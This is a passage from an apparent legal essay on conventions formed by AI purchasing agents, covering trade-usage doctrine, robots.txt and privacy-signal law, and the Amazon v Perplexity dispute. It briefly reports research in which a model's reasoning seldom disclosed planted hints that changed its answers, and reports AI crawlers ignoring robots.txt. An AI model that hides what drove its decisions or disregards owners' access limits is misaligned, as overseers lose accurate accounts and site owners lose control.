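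A sentence in an agent's records such as "I must accept before the quote lapses" is weak evidence of what drove the agent's behaviour, and weaker evidence still of what its principal believed. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, distinguishes a record of what an agent did from a record of why it did it. Companies are getting good at keeping the first kind, which covers the agent's instructions, authority and commitments, but a reliable record of reasons may not exist. Hoffman cites Anthropic research in which researchers planted hints that changed a model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

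### Whether a million copies make a general practice

If a million people use copies of one agent, Article 7 attributes each purchase to a different person. All of them then count as following the practice, even though it may result from a setting that one company chose and none of them knows about.

Whether the copies count depends on why the law enforces usages. One reason is to protect expectations, and for that purpose the copies count. A supplier that sees 95% of agents give up on a quote after 30 seconds can predict what the next one will do, whether the agents come from one company or a hundred.

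The other reason is that a usage is likely to be a good rule. Praštalo describes the common argument that traders try out practices, keep those that work and drop the rest. This gives a court some reason to trust a practice that many traders have chosen separately. It has little such reason when the practice comes from copies of one agent, because their users did not separately choose the deadline.

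A formula from statistics shows how much is lost. If *n* observations are all correlated with one another to the degree *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Identical copies have an *r* of 1, so a million of them are worth one. Using different models may not help much. Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, gave six models from different companies the same questions about 119 contracts, and the models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.54. By the formula, the six were worth about 1.6 independent models. Even a million models with that correlation would be worth fewer than two. Those questions were not about trading habits, so the figure for a market could be quite different.

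A court could reasonably accept the conduct of copies of the same AI agent as some evidence that a practice exists, while giving it almost no weight as evidence that the practice is reasonable. The Code's presumption that an accepted usage is reasonable makes little sense if the acceptance came from one product team.

### Whether a provider can create a usage by changing a default

Suppose Meta set Muse on Monday to abandon every quote after 30 seconds. If Muse kept its late-November share of agent orders on Forter's network, more than half of those orders would follow the limit by the end of the week. The limit could still qualify as a usage under the Code even though it was new.

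American courts faced a similar question over shrink-wrap terms, the licence terms that software companies began to print on or inside the box. In *Step-Saver v Wyse* (1991), a company had repeatedly bought copies of a program in boxes that carried a disclaimer of warranties. A federal appeals court held that sending the same terms many times did not establish a course of dealing when neither side had ever acted on them. In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court enforced a licence found inside the box because the buyer had a chance to read the terms and return the software, not because such licences were common.

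Praštalo gives a further reason to doubt that repetition turns printed terms into usages. Traders do not need to write down a rule they expect to apply anyway, so if they keep putting it in their contracts, it may not have become a usage yet.

Repetition can still change what people expect. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study of 48,154 people shopping for software online, which found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence. They also cite evidence that consumers learn what to expect of contracts from those companies have already given them. A company could therefore impose a term for years and then cite the resulting expectation to justify it.

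Muse's 30-second default would have a stronger claim to be binding than an unread disclaimer, because the agents would act on it with every quote. It would be harder to establish whether anyone else had adopted it. If suppliers had paid to rebuild their stock systems around the limit, and other developers' agents had adjusted to it, the practice might survive even if Meta reversed the setting. If the practice would disappear with the next update, a court would do better to treat it as Meta's product design.

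### How the answer depends on the buyer

Even if agents and suppliers have a usage that quotes lapse after 30 seconds, the supplier must show that it binds this buyer. Under the Code and the UN convention, that depends largely on whether the buyer should have known about it. The building firm buys supplies regularly, which counts against it. But nobody had published the limit, and if the firm had asked other builders, it would probably have found that they hadn't heard of it either. After the supplier's first refusal, however, the firm can hardly say it had no reason to know if it accepts another quote after two minutes the following week.

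A firm with its own purchasing agent is in a weaker position. Its agent may have come across the limit thousands of times, and the firm could have found it in the agent's records. The Utah court that held a broker's customer to the rules of the stock exchange would probably see little difference between that customer and the firm.

The same deadline can also be reasonable for one buyer and not for another. Thirty seconds is ample for software, but a person may need longer than that just to read the list of materials. The supplier could easily have avoided the dispute by printing "valid for 30 seconds" on the quote, so it has a weak case for asking a court to enforce a deadline it did not disclose.

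Express terms could also settle the matter. If the supplier's website says that prices are good until the end of the day, that promise overrides the agents' practice. If the quote clearly states the 30-second limit, the supplier doesn't need to rely on a usage, because the stated limit would usually bind a business buyer. A business can also state in its own terms that it treats quotes as open for a day, though it must think to do this before it knows there is a problem.

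The rules change again if the buyer is a homeowner. The UN convention generally does not cover goods bought for personal use, and the UNIDROIT Principles are for commercial contracts. In the United States, the Code does apply, but a homeowner is not in a trade whose practices they should know. The Model Law leaves consumer protection in place, and its Article 10 prevents a business from excusing a breach of the law by saying that it used an automated system. If consumer law required the seller to honour a displayed price, the seller could not blame its software for changing it.

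| | Firm using an agent | Building firm's human buyer | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a practice in the buyer's trade? | Probably, if most agents and suppliers follow it | Doubtful, if people who buy by hand don't | The buyer is not in the trade |
| Should the buyer have known? | Probably | Not the first time | No |
| Is the limit reasonable without notice? | Often | Rarely | Almost never |
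| Likely price after a two-minute acceptance | $4,300 | $4,000, or $4,300 after an earlier refusal | $4,000 |

These are predictions from general rules, and a judge could disagree with any of them. The firm with an agent might still win in England if its staff had never heard of the limit. The human buyer might lose under the UNIDROIT Principles if enough people in the trade came to know of the practice and the judge thought 30 seconds reasonable. The Principles do not require a party to have known of the practice.

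### What agents' records could prove

Praštalo explains that courts have lacked the statistics Bernstein looked for because traders rarely publish their contracts, and a research project big enough to settle the question would usually cost more than the dispute is worth. Agents could change this, because each quote, acceptance and refusal can leave a timestamped record.

The most obvious statistic could still mislead a court. Suppose a marketplace's records show the following.

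| Time from quote to acceptance | Acceptances | Supplier honoured the price |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 seconds | 950,000 | 99% |
| 25 to 30 seconds | 2,000 | 97% |
| 30 to 35 seconds | 1,500 | 4% |
| Over 35 seconds | 1,500 | 3% |

The evidence of a 30-second limit is how suppliers treated acceptances close to it. They honoured 97% of those that came just before 30 seconds and 4% of those that came just after. If suppliers had refused late orders only because prices had moved or stock had run out, the share honoured would have fallen gradually. Buyers accepted within 30 seconds in 99.7% of cases, but that alone does not show a limit, because software is fast and would have accepted about as quickly if every quote stayed open for a week.

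Such records would be far better evidence than an employee's word that a practice is customary. But the refusals might all come from one company's stock software, which would raise the problem of copies again. The records also show what suppliers do without showing that buyers accept their right to do it, which is the same weakness as in Bernstein's hay survey.

Access to the data is another difficulty, because marketplaces and AI developers would hold most of it. A small building firm could not easily check figures that a marketplace had prepared for one of its suppliers. The parties may also agree to exclude some evidence. Hoffman drafted a sample clause that would stop either side from using agents' prompts, settings or reasoning to interpret their contract, except in matters such as fraud and disputes over an agent's authority. The clause would not clearly exclude a marketplace's statistics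 about other people's deals.

### Using AI to find usages and missing terms

Praštalo proposes an AI system that would find usages and also help to create them. He doubts that traders would hand over their contracts, which contain prices and other secrets. Contracts would also be a poor place to look for rules that traders leave unwritten. Training the system on court decisions alone would repeat whatever courts had already got wrong. He would therefore ask traders to submit practices directly, in these steps:

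1. A trader describes a practice it follows with a partner, giving the trade, where both are based, how long they have followed it and what its advantages are.
2. The partner receives a link, and confirms the description or suggests changes.
3. Other traders ask the system how to handle a recurring problem, and it suggests practices from the database.
4. Those who adopt a practice report this, and the count grows.
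5. When enough traders follow a practice, the system presents the figures and suggests that it has become a usage. A person then confirms or rejects the finding.

In a dispute, a party could use the figures to show how widely traders follow a practice and in which countries. Praštalo would offer free access to premium features in return for data from traders, who are busy and otherwise have little reason to contribute. Purchasing agents could remove that obstacle by reporting automatically.

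The main weakness is that traders would submit practices they want others to adopt, so the database would partly measure enthusiasm. Large suppliers with time to fill in forms could be overrepresented. The system would also recommend the practices whose popularity it counts. If a million copies of an agent asked it how long a quote should last and all took its advice, the figures would soon show a widespread usage that the system had created. A court would need to know how many traders had followed the practice before the system began recommending it.

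Sometimes there will be no usage to explain an ambiguous phrase, as when two agents with no history between them make a single deal overnight. Hoffman compares this to *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which a buyer and a seller agreed on cotton from a ship called *Peerless* without realising that there were two ships of that name. Hoffman suggests that such cases could become an ordinary problem in agent commerce.

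Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel tested whether the rest of a contract can reveal a missing term. They hid one clause in each of three real contracts, which covered a musician's booking, a lawyer's fee and a supply of bottles. Readers saw a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled and chose among four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
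| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six AI models | 88% |
| AI models without the contract | 68% |
| AI models with the contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models did about as well, at 87%, on the 119 commercial contracts, most of which companies had filed in 2026. They were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual practice or legal rule, and 60% of the time when it did not. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the clauses into the two groups. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a conventional rule.

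The results are impressive, but they would help the judge less with the 30-second quote. A quote that contains only a price and a quantity gives a model almost no text to work from, so the test without the contract is the closer comparison. In that test, the models did as well as before on the fee and bottle contracts but barely better than chance on the musician's. The parties to those contracts had also agreed on the hidden clauses and written them down, whereas the supplier and the buyer had never agreed on a deadline. Arbel and Hoffman say their results reveal little about cases in which the parties disagreed.

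A model's answer may also not be independent of the practice in dispute. If purchasing agents had settled on 30 seconds because of a bias in the model they share, and a judge asked that model how long such a quote normally lasts, the same bias could shape the answer the judge took as evidence. Asking a second model would be a partial check at best, because the six often made the same mistakes.

Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can challenge, with the model, its version and the prompt disclosed. They also warn that the method may fail people who don't share a trade's assumptions, and mention the inexperienced painting contractor whom an appeals court excused in 1979. The human buyer has a similar defence. Even if a model correctly predicted that quotes between agents last 30 seconds, the judge would still have to decide whether someone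 outside that group had any way of knowing it.

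## How robots.txt and browser privacy signals gained legal effect

A technical convention can also gain legal effect without a court finding that it is a custom or a usage of trade. A regulator can write it into a rule, or a court can consider it when applying a statute about something else. Robots.txt and Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that signals to websites not to sell the user's data, have gained some legal force in these ways. People devised both for machines to follow, so neither is a convention that AI agents formed among themselves.

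### From a mailing list to an internet standard

Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically, for example to build a search engine's index. In the early 1990s, badly written crawlers sometimes overloaded websites. In February 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British company Nexor, proposed that each site's owner list the pages crawlers should avoid in a text file at a fixed address. By June, people on a mailing list for crawler authors had settled on a format. Koster noted at the time that nobody enforced it. A file today might look like this:

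```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

The site's owner uses the first two lines to ask OpenAI's GPTBot to stay away from the whole site, and the last two to ask every other crawler to avoid the checkout pages.

The name and format of robots.txt are a convention in Lewis's sense, but obeying the file is not, because a crawler can collect more pages by ignoring it, whatever other crawlers do. Search companies mostly obeyed anyway. Site owners wanted visitors from search engines, and search companies wanted to avoid being blocked.

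In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published the robots.txt format as RFC 9309. Koster wrote it with three Google employees. Under the standard, a crawler may visit every page of a site that has no robots.txt file, but if the server fails when the crawler requests the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. RFC 9309 also states that the rules in the file are not access authorisation.

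### Whether AI crawlers obey

Thunderbit (2026), a company that sells scraping software, read the robots.txt files of 7,248 of the 10,000 most visited websites and found that 20.3% contained a request for at least one AI crawler to stay out. The figure does not measure whether crawlers complied.

In a 2025 study, Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University varied the instructions in robots.txt files on the university's websites and tracked how well 130 self-declared bots complied over 40 days. The bots complied less often when the instructions were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely read the file. TollBit, unlike the Duke researchers, has a commercial interest in the problem because it helps publishers charge AI companies for access. It reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024.

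Companies also disagree about which programs robots.txt covers. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare set up new websites that barred all bots, then found that the AI search company Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified some of the traffic, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler. Google takes a similar view of its own tools, which generally ignore robots.txt when a user has asked for a page. If that view prevails, robots.txt will not apply to most shopping agents, because users send them.

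### American courts and the "keep off the grass" ruling

Few American courts have considered the legal meaning of robots.txt. For *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, Goldman searched a large case database and found only 17 results. Two of the older cases concerned website owners who had not objected to copying. In *Field v Google* (2006), an author knew that a standard tag, related to robots.txt, would stop Google from showing stored copies of his pages, but he chose not to use it. The court held that he had given Google an implied licence. In *Associated Press v Meltwater* (2013), another court refused to infer a licence from the absence of robots.txt instructions, because that would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing the copying.

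The publisher Ziff Davis did object, alleging that it had used robots.txt to tell GPTBot to stay out and that OpenAI still copied its articles. One of its claims relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A password is one example, since a visitor must supply it to get in.

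On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim. He compared robots.txt to a keep-off-the-grass sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice. It said that robots.txt was a universal standard, that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey it by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use it before reconfiguring GPTBot to bypass it.

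Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, rejected the new version of the claim three days later. Even if all the allegations were true, robots.txt would stop only crawlers whose makers had chosen to obey it. Reputable companies' practice of obeying the file did not turn a request into a barrier. Evidence of that practice might have helped prove a usage of trade, but section 1201 depends on how the measure works.

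The ruling did not settle whether OpenAI had infringed copyright. Neither did the judge's dismissal of a claim for unjust enrichment, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports. Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* shows OpenAI still contesting related claims by news companies in June 2026. Goldman says the ruling also leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or unauthorised access, although a company that scrapes websites would certainly cite it.

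### How the European Union refers to robots.txt

European law gives robots.txt a clearer role through incorporation by reference, in which a rule gives effect to a document written by someone else by naming it. The reference comes at the end of a chain:

1. The 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable.
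2. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.
3. The EU's 2025 code of practice offers a way to show compliance with the Act. In its copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it.

Unlike the Act, the code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still respect machine-readable reservations, but can try to show that it does so in another way. According to the code, following it does not guarantee compliance with copyright law.

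The reference to RFC 9309 extends to later versions if the IETF shows that AI companies and content providers can implement them. The IETF, an engineering body, could therefore change what signatories have to do without a new vote in Brussels. A rule that named only the 2022 version would prevent this, but it would become outdated as the technology changed.

Robots.txt is also an awkward way to reserve copyright. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) called this use controversial because the file was not designed for it. The website's operator controls the file, so a photographer whose pictures appear on an agency's site cannot edit it. Website owners may also fear that they will lose visitors if they block a search company's crawler. The code only encourages signatories that run search engines to prevent that loss.

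### The LAION case and the list of opt-outs

The German case *Kneschke v LAION* concerned a notice in ordinary language, although people sometimes cite it as a ruling on robots.txt. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset of images and descriptions. The website that displayed the picture had reserved rights in its terms and conditions.

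In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that a reservation of rights written in ordinary language could be machine-readable because language models can interpret it. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains that the appeal court disagreed on 10 December 2025. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the appeal court required that software be able to read the reservation and act on it by automatically excluding the content. The court applied this test to the technology of late 2021, when LAION made the copies, so the same wording might pass today. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) reports that the court also found that an exception for scientific research covered the copying regardless of the reservation.

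The test seems to favour robots.txt, because a crawler can follow its instructions without interpreting a sentence. But the test isn't settled law. A case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, listed the dispute as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in July 2026. Courts elsewhere have also disagreed. Open Future contrasts a 2024 Amsterdam decision, which required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process, with an October 2025 Danish decision that accepted a prohibition in a website's public data policy.

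The European Commission has been trying to reduce this uncertainty with a list of opt-out methods that code signatories must respect. It plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven methods and revealed strong disagreement. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which presents the technology industry's view, says that participants were still divided at a workshop in June 2026 and that the Commission postponed the next one. The piece argues that only robots.txt is mature enough to use and that the IETF should improve it.

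Even that would require agreement on what the instructions mean. An owner might want to allow search but not the training of AI models, and the original format has no way to express that choice. An IETF group has been trying to define terms that would. By December 2025 its draft contained only two, and the group was not close to agreeing on either. Cloudflare and a group of publishers had each released their own vocabularies. By naming robots.txt, the code gives owners and AI companies a reason to keep using it while alternatives compete, which could strengthen any lock-in.

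### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are technically very similar, since each adds a short message to the requests a browser sends to websites. The first conveys a user's request not to be tracked across the web, and the second conveys a request that sites not sell or share the user's personal data.

The US Federal Trade Commission backed the idea of a Do Not Track signal in 2010, and every major browser offered one by the end of 2012, but most websites ignored it. Advertisers and privacy groups couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. The dispute worsened when Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, because advertisers objected that a default signal did not express the user's choice. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by saying that it did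 not respond. The World Wide Web Consortium closed its Do Not Track working group in 2019.

Privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. Californians already had a legal right to tell businesses not to sell their personal data, and rules that took effect two months earlier required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid use of that right. The state's attorney general soon confirmed that the new signal qualified. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal.

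A legal penalty can give a website a reason to honour a privacy signal it would otherwise ignore. Suppose a site has a billion page views a year and earns $10 per thousand views from visitors it tracks, but $6 from those it does not. If 10% of views come with a signal, honouring it costs the site $400,000 a year. The cost is the same whatever other sites do, so the site has no reason to honour the signal even if most others do. But if ignoring the signal risks a $1.2 million penalty, the site does better to honour it once the chance of having to pay is above one in three.

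| Signal and place | How the law refers to it | Result of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track, California | A statute requires sites to disclose their response | None, if the site discloses this |
| Global Privacy Control, California | Regulations require businesses to honour signals with certain features | Possible penalties |
| Global Privacy Control, Colorado | The attorney general names it on a public list | Possible penalties |

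Global Privacy Control seems to have gained more legal force than Do Not Track mainly because it was tied to a legal right. Its clearer message also helped, since "do not sell my data" corresponds to a right defined in a statute. Popularity does not explain the difference, because Chrome and Safari had both offered Do Not Track, and neither had Global Privacy Control built in when Sephora settled. Do Not Track itself gained some force in 2023, when a Berlin court held that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored the signal, because European data protection law lets people object by automated means to the use of their data.

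California's regulations cover any provider's signal if it is in a format that businesses commonly use and recognise, and if the provider makes clear to users what it does. The duty to honour a signal therefore still depends partly on convention, because a new signal that no business recognised would not qualify. From January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

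Legal force hasn't produced full compliance. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers and found that about 30% appeared to ignore the signal.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Robots.txt and the privacy signals let one side state its wishes in a form that software can read. *Amazon v Perplexity* concerns a conflict between the wishes of a shop and those of its customer. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Comet browser's shopping assistant out of the store, tried to block the assistant, and then sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

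Judge Maxine Chesney granted the preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. FBT Gibbons concluded at the time that a merchant's prohibition overrides a user's permission. But the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order a week later (Digital Commerce 360, 2026) and set it aside on 4 August.

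The appeal turned on how the assistant works:

1. The user asks it to find something on Amazon.
2. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser, running on the user's computer, carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that the judges were wary because the statute is also a criminal law, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The result resembles UNCITRAL's rule, which attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system.

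The same reasoning might not protect an agent that runs on its developer's servers and connects to the shop directly. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid such connections. Two agents that do the same task could therefore have different legal positions because of where the software runs, which few shoppers would know.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

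### Who sets the terms of access

The judges limited the August ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws, so it did not give shoppers a right to use an agent. In a footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A shop's ban on agents can therefore still matter, but the customer may be the one who breaks it.

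Amazon took this approach when it began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Amazon's notice said that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". As long as Amazon can recognise the agent, it can also enforce the ban by blocking it, without waiting for a court.

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block and Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself. Amazon told reporters that shopping apps should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also said Muse appeared to capture customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see users' passwords.

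A convention that agents identify themselves would help shops detect fraud and honour their customers' choices, but it would also make agents easier to block. If shops use the information mainly to exclude agents, each developer does better to leave its agents unidentified whatever other developers do, so the convention is unlikely to form on its own. A law could require agents to identify themselves and shops to treat those that comply fairly, or shops could offer identified agents better service.

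The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, writes that if every website's terms bind its visitors, people could become legally liable for doing ordinary things without researching each site's rules. But he also writes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that website owners need some power to exclude hostile programs, though they tend to claim more than they need.

### Conventions that nobody has written down

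The European code can refer to RFC 9309 because the standard has a number, a fixed text and a publisher. The 30-second limit on quotes has none of these. Before a regulator could refer to it, somebody would have to write it down and decide, for instance, whether the time starts when the supplier sends the quote or when the buyer receives it, and whether the limit applies to people. The agents' habits might not settle those questions. The resulting rule would partly be the drafter's work, even if the 30-second figure came from the agents.

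These histories also suggest that wide adoption is not enough to make a convention law. Ziff Davis alleged that nearly all reputable companies observed robots.txt, but still lost its claim. Global Privacy Control gained legal force while far fewer browsers had it than had Do Not Track, which did not gain that force despite being in every major browser. A better predictor is whether the convention helps people use an existing right or perform an existing duty. The 30-second limit has no obvious link to such a right or duty, but a rule that sellers must honour displayed prices could give regulators a reason to require an expiry time on every quote.

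These are only a handful of cases, and lawyers know about them because they led to disputes or regulations. People had also argued openly about robots.txt and the browser signals for years before regulators acted. A convention among agents might never receive that scrutiny if no person noticed it.

Agents could eventually replace some of these fixed signals with bargaining. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that creators' agents negotiate with other agents over access to their work, credit and payment. A photographer could then ask for terms that robots.txt cannot express. But the agents might collude or fail to coordinate, so Jurcys and Fenwick want legal rules, technical controls and institutional oversight to correct such failures before they spread. If the agents settled on a usual price for a photograph, that price would be an emergent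 convention, unlike robots.txt.

Machine-readable terms would not necessarily help people who deal with a shop directly. In the LAION case, a notice written for people failed because software in 2021 could not act on it. The buyer at the small building firm has the opposite problem. If suppliers published the 30-second limit in a file that only purchasing agents read, every agent would have notice of it, but the buyer would still see a quote with a price and a quantity and no deadline.

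## Governance responses compared

A law could require suppliers to print the deadline on every quote they send to a person. That would help the buyer at the small building firm, but only with this one convention, and only after someone had noticed it. Courts, legislatures, standards bodies and private institutions could also respond to agents' conventions more generally. Earlier disputes over trade rules suggest four questions for judging these responses.

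1. Can the people a convention affects find out about it? In 1979 an American court excused an inexperienced painting contractor from a usage it had no reason to know.
2. Can they contest it before somebody with the power to reject it? Judge Learned Hand could decide that tug companies should have bought radios, whatever most of them did.
3. Can they leave it without serious loss? A small exporter can't realistically avoid the banks' rules for letters of credit.
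4. Can they have it changed? The IETF can revise the robots.txt standard, but nobody can revise a habit that has no owner.

The people affected include outsiders, such as the Arctic communities whose whales the American fleet killed. Each response also has drawbacks, including legal fees, slower trade and the risk of a badly drafted rule.

The four aims can conflict. A rule that never changes is easier to learn, and a deadline that anyone may ignore doesn't help suppliers plan their stock. A convention can also do harm even if people know all about it. For example, customers who can see that all four suppliers charge $205 for a panel still have to pay that price.

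### The case for leaving conventions alone

A government that interferes with a convention has to do better than the people who follow it. In *Customary rules versus designed rules*, Zdybel uses game theory to work out when that is likely. In the model, people don't know what others want. For example, a tradesman who can either finish on time or do better work may not know which his customers prefer.

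Under custom, people learn what to expect of one another by trial and error. When a tradesman delivers late to do better work, for example, the customer's reaction shows him whether it was worth the wait. People also learn by cooperating before anyone else does, or by punishing somebody who didn't expect it. After a limited number of trials, they know enough about one another for their expectations to settle. A rule that makes more distinctions takes more trials to learn, so custom tends to produce simple rules.

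A designed rule comes from a third party that tells everyone in advance what to do, as a traffic light does. Drivers who expect others to obey the light do best to obey it too, and they don't need to know where anyone else is going. People can see whether a complicated designed rule works as quickly as they can with a simple one, so designed rules can make many more distinctions than customs can.

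People have to accept or reject a designed rule as a whole. They can't drop one bad clause without endangering the coordination that the rest provides, so a lobbyist's clause or a drafter's mistake can survive. Custom is harder to capture because changes usually have to benefit everyone who takes part. That requirement also blocks changes that would help some people more than they would hurt others.

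Suppose keeping quotes open for five minutes would cost suppliers $2 per quote and save human buyers $6. Suppliers won't adopt the five-minute deadline by custom unless buyers pay them at least $2 per quote, but a law could require it. Suppliers could also lobby for a law that cut the deadline to ten seconds, even if it cost buyers $6 for every $2 it saved suppliers.

On Zdybel's account, custom could produce a single deadline for everyone. Someone would probably have to draft a rule that sets one deadline for agents, a longer one for people and an exception for sudden price changes.

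There is also a practical case for waiting. Agents still place under 1% of orders, and developers revise their protocols every few months. A law written now could preserve an arrangement that firms would otherwise drop by next year.

The main weakness of the argument for leaving conventions alone is that custom reflects only the interests of those who help form it. The human buyer has no part in the agents' trial and error, so the buyer's losses don't influence the result. Copies of one agent also add little new trial and error. And by the time the harm is clear, lock-in may have made the convention hard to remove. Leaving conventions alone makes most sense when the people who follow them bear the consequences, as when two companies' agents agree to exchange temperatures in Celsius.

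### Letting courts decide

Courts could deal with agents' practices as disputes arise. They have historically adapted the law to new technologies this way, as the law professor David Hoffman observed on a podcast described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026). A judge hears from both sides and can treat a firm with a purchasing agent differently from a person buying without one. A mistaken judgment also does less damage at first than a mistaken statute, which applies to everyone at once.

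But few people would sue over $300. If a lawsuit costs $5,000 that the winner can't recover, no buyer will challenge the 30-second limit alone, even if 10,000 buyers lose $300 each, or $3 million in total. A class action could combine their claims. Hoffman and his fellow guest discussed such actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or even millions of transactions. In the United States, however, sellers can often prevent class actions with a contract clause that requires each customer to go through arbitration individually.

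Judges could also refuse to treat a machine-made practice as a usage until the person it would bind had notice of it or had ratified it (accepted it afterwards). This stricter test would protect the human buyer on the first late acceptance, but a loose definition of ratification would make it worthless for firms that use agents.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, heads the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations. In the association's podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, she gives the example of a manufacturer whose purchasing agent has a configuration error. Over a weekend, the agent makes 12,000 deals on terms that require the manufacturer to cover claims against its suppliers, including those arising from the suppliers' own conduct. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. She thinks that by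 the time anyone discovers the problem, the company will have ratified most of the deals, because it accepted the benefits with notice of the terms, even though no person had read them.

A court might not treat paying an invoice as ratification, since American agency law generally requires a person to know the important facts before ratifying a deal. If payment were enough, every firm with a purchasing agent would soon have ratified the 30-second limit. The test should therefore require that a person learned of the practice and then carried on.

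The best objection is that firms could avoid inconvenient usages by staying ignorant of them, and newcomers would have less reason to learn how a trade works. This is a serious problem for old customs that nobody thinks to mention. It is less serious for a deadline in software, because the supplier can disclose it in one line on the quote, while the buyer might have to study thousands of transactions to discover it.

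Consumers could be exempt from agents' usages altogether. British law already points in this direction. *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that retailers must make sure consumers understand key information, such as their right to cancel. Sending the information to a consumer's agent is probably not enough. An exemption would cost sellers money, which they might recover through higher prices. If 2% of consumers' orders arrived after the agents' deadline and honouring each one cost the seller $10, the cost would average 20 cents per consumer order. The exemption would not help the small building firm, because it is a business.

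In *'Customary Internet-ional Law'* (2010), Chik, a legal scholar in Singapore, proposed making it easier for online practices to become law. He argued that technology changes faster than legislatures can act and that national laws are poorly suited to cross-border dealings. His proposed rules, adapted from customary international law, would determine when an internet custom had become binding. Such customs would fill gaps and help courts interpret statutes, but would normally give way to written law. Companies, users and governments would create customs through their behaviour, and judges, academics and empirical researchers would identify them by a set procedure.

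Chik's procedure was appealing partly because it seemed democratic, as the law would come from the people who used the internet most. That argument doesn't carry over well to AI agents, because the most active participants could be a million copies of one product, whose users never chose the practice. The procedure's other attraction was its speed, but this would leave outsiders less time to object. A version of it could still be useful if researchers published the conventions they found and people could dispute them before any court relied on them.

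### The European Law Institute's rules and draft terms

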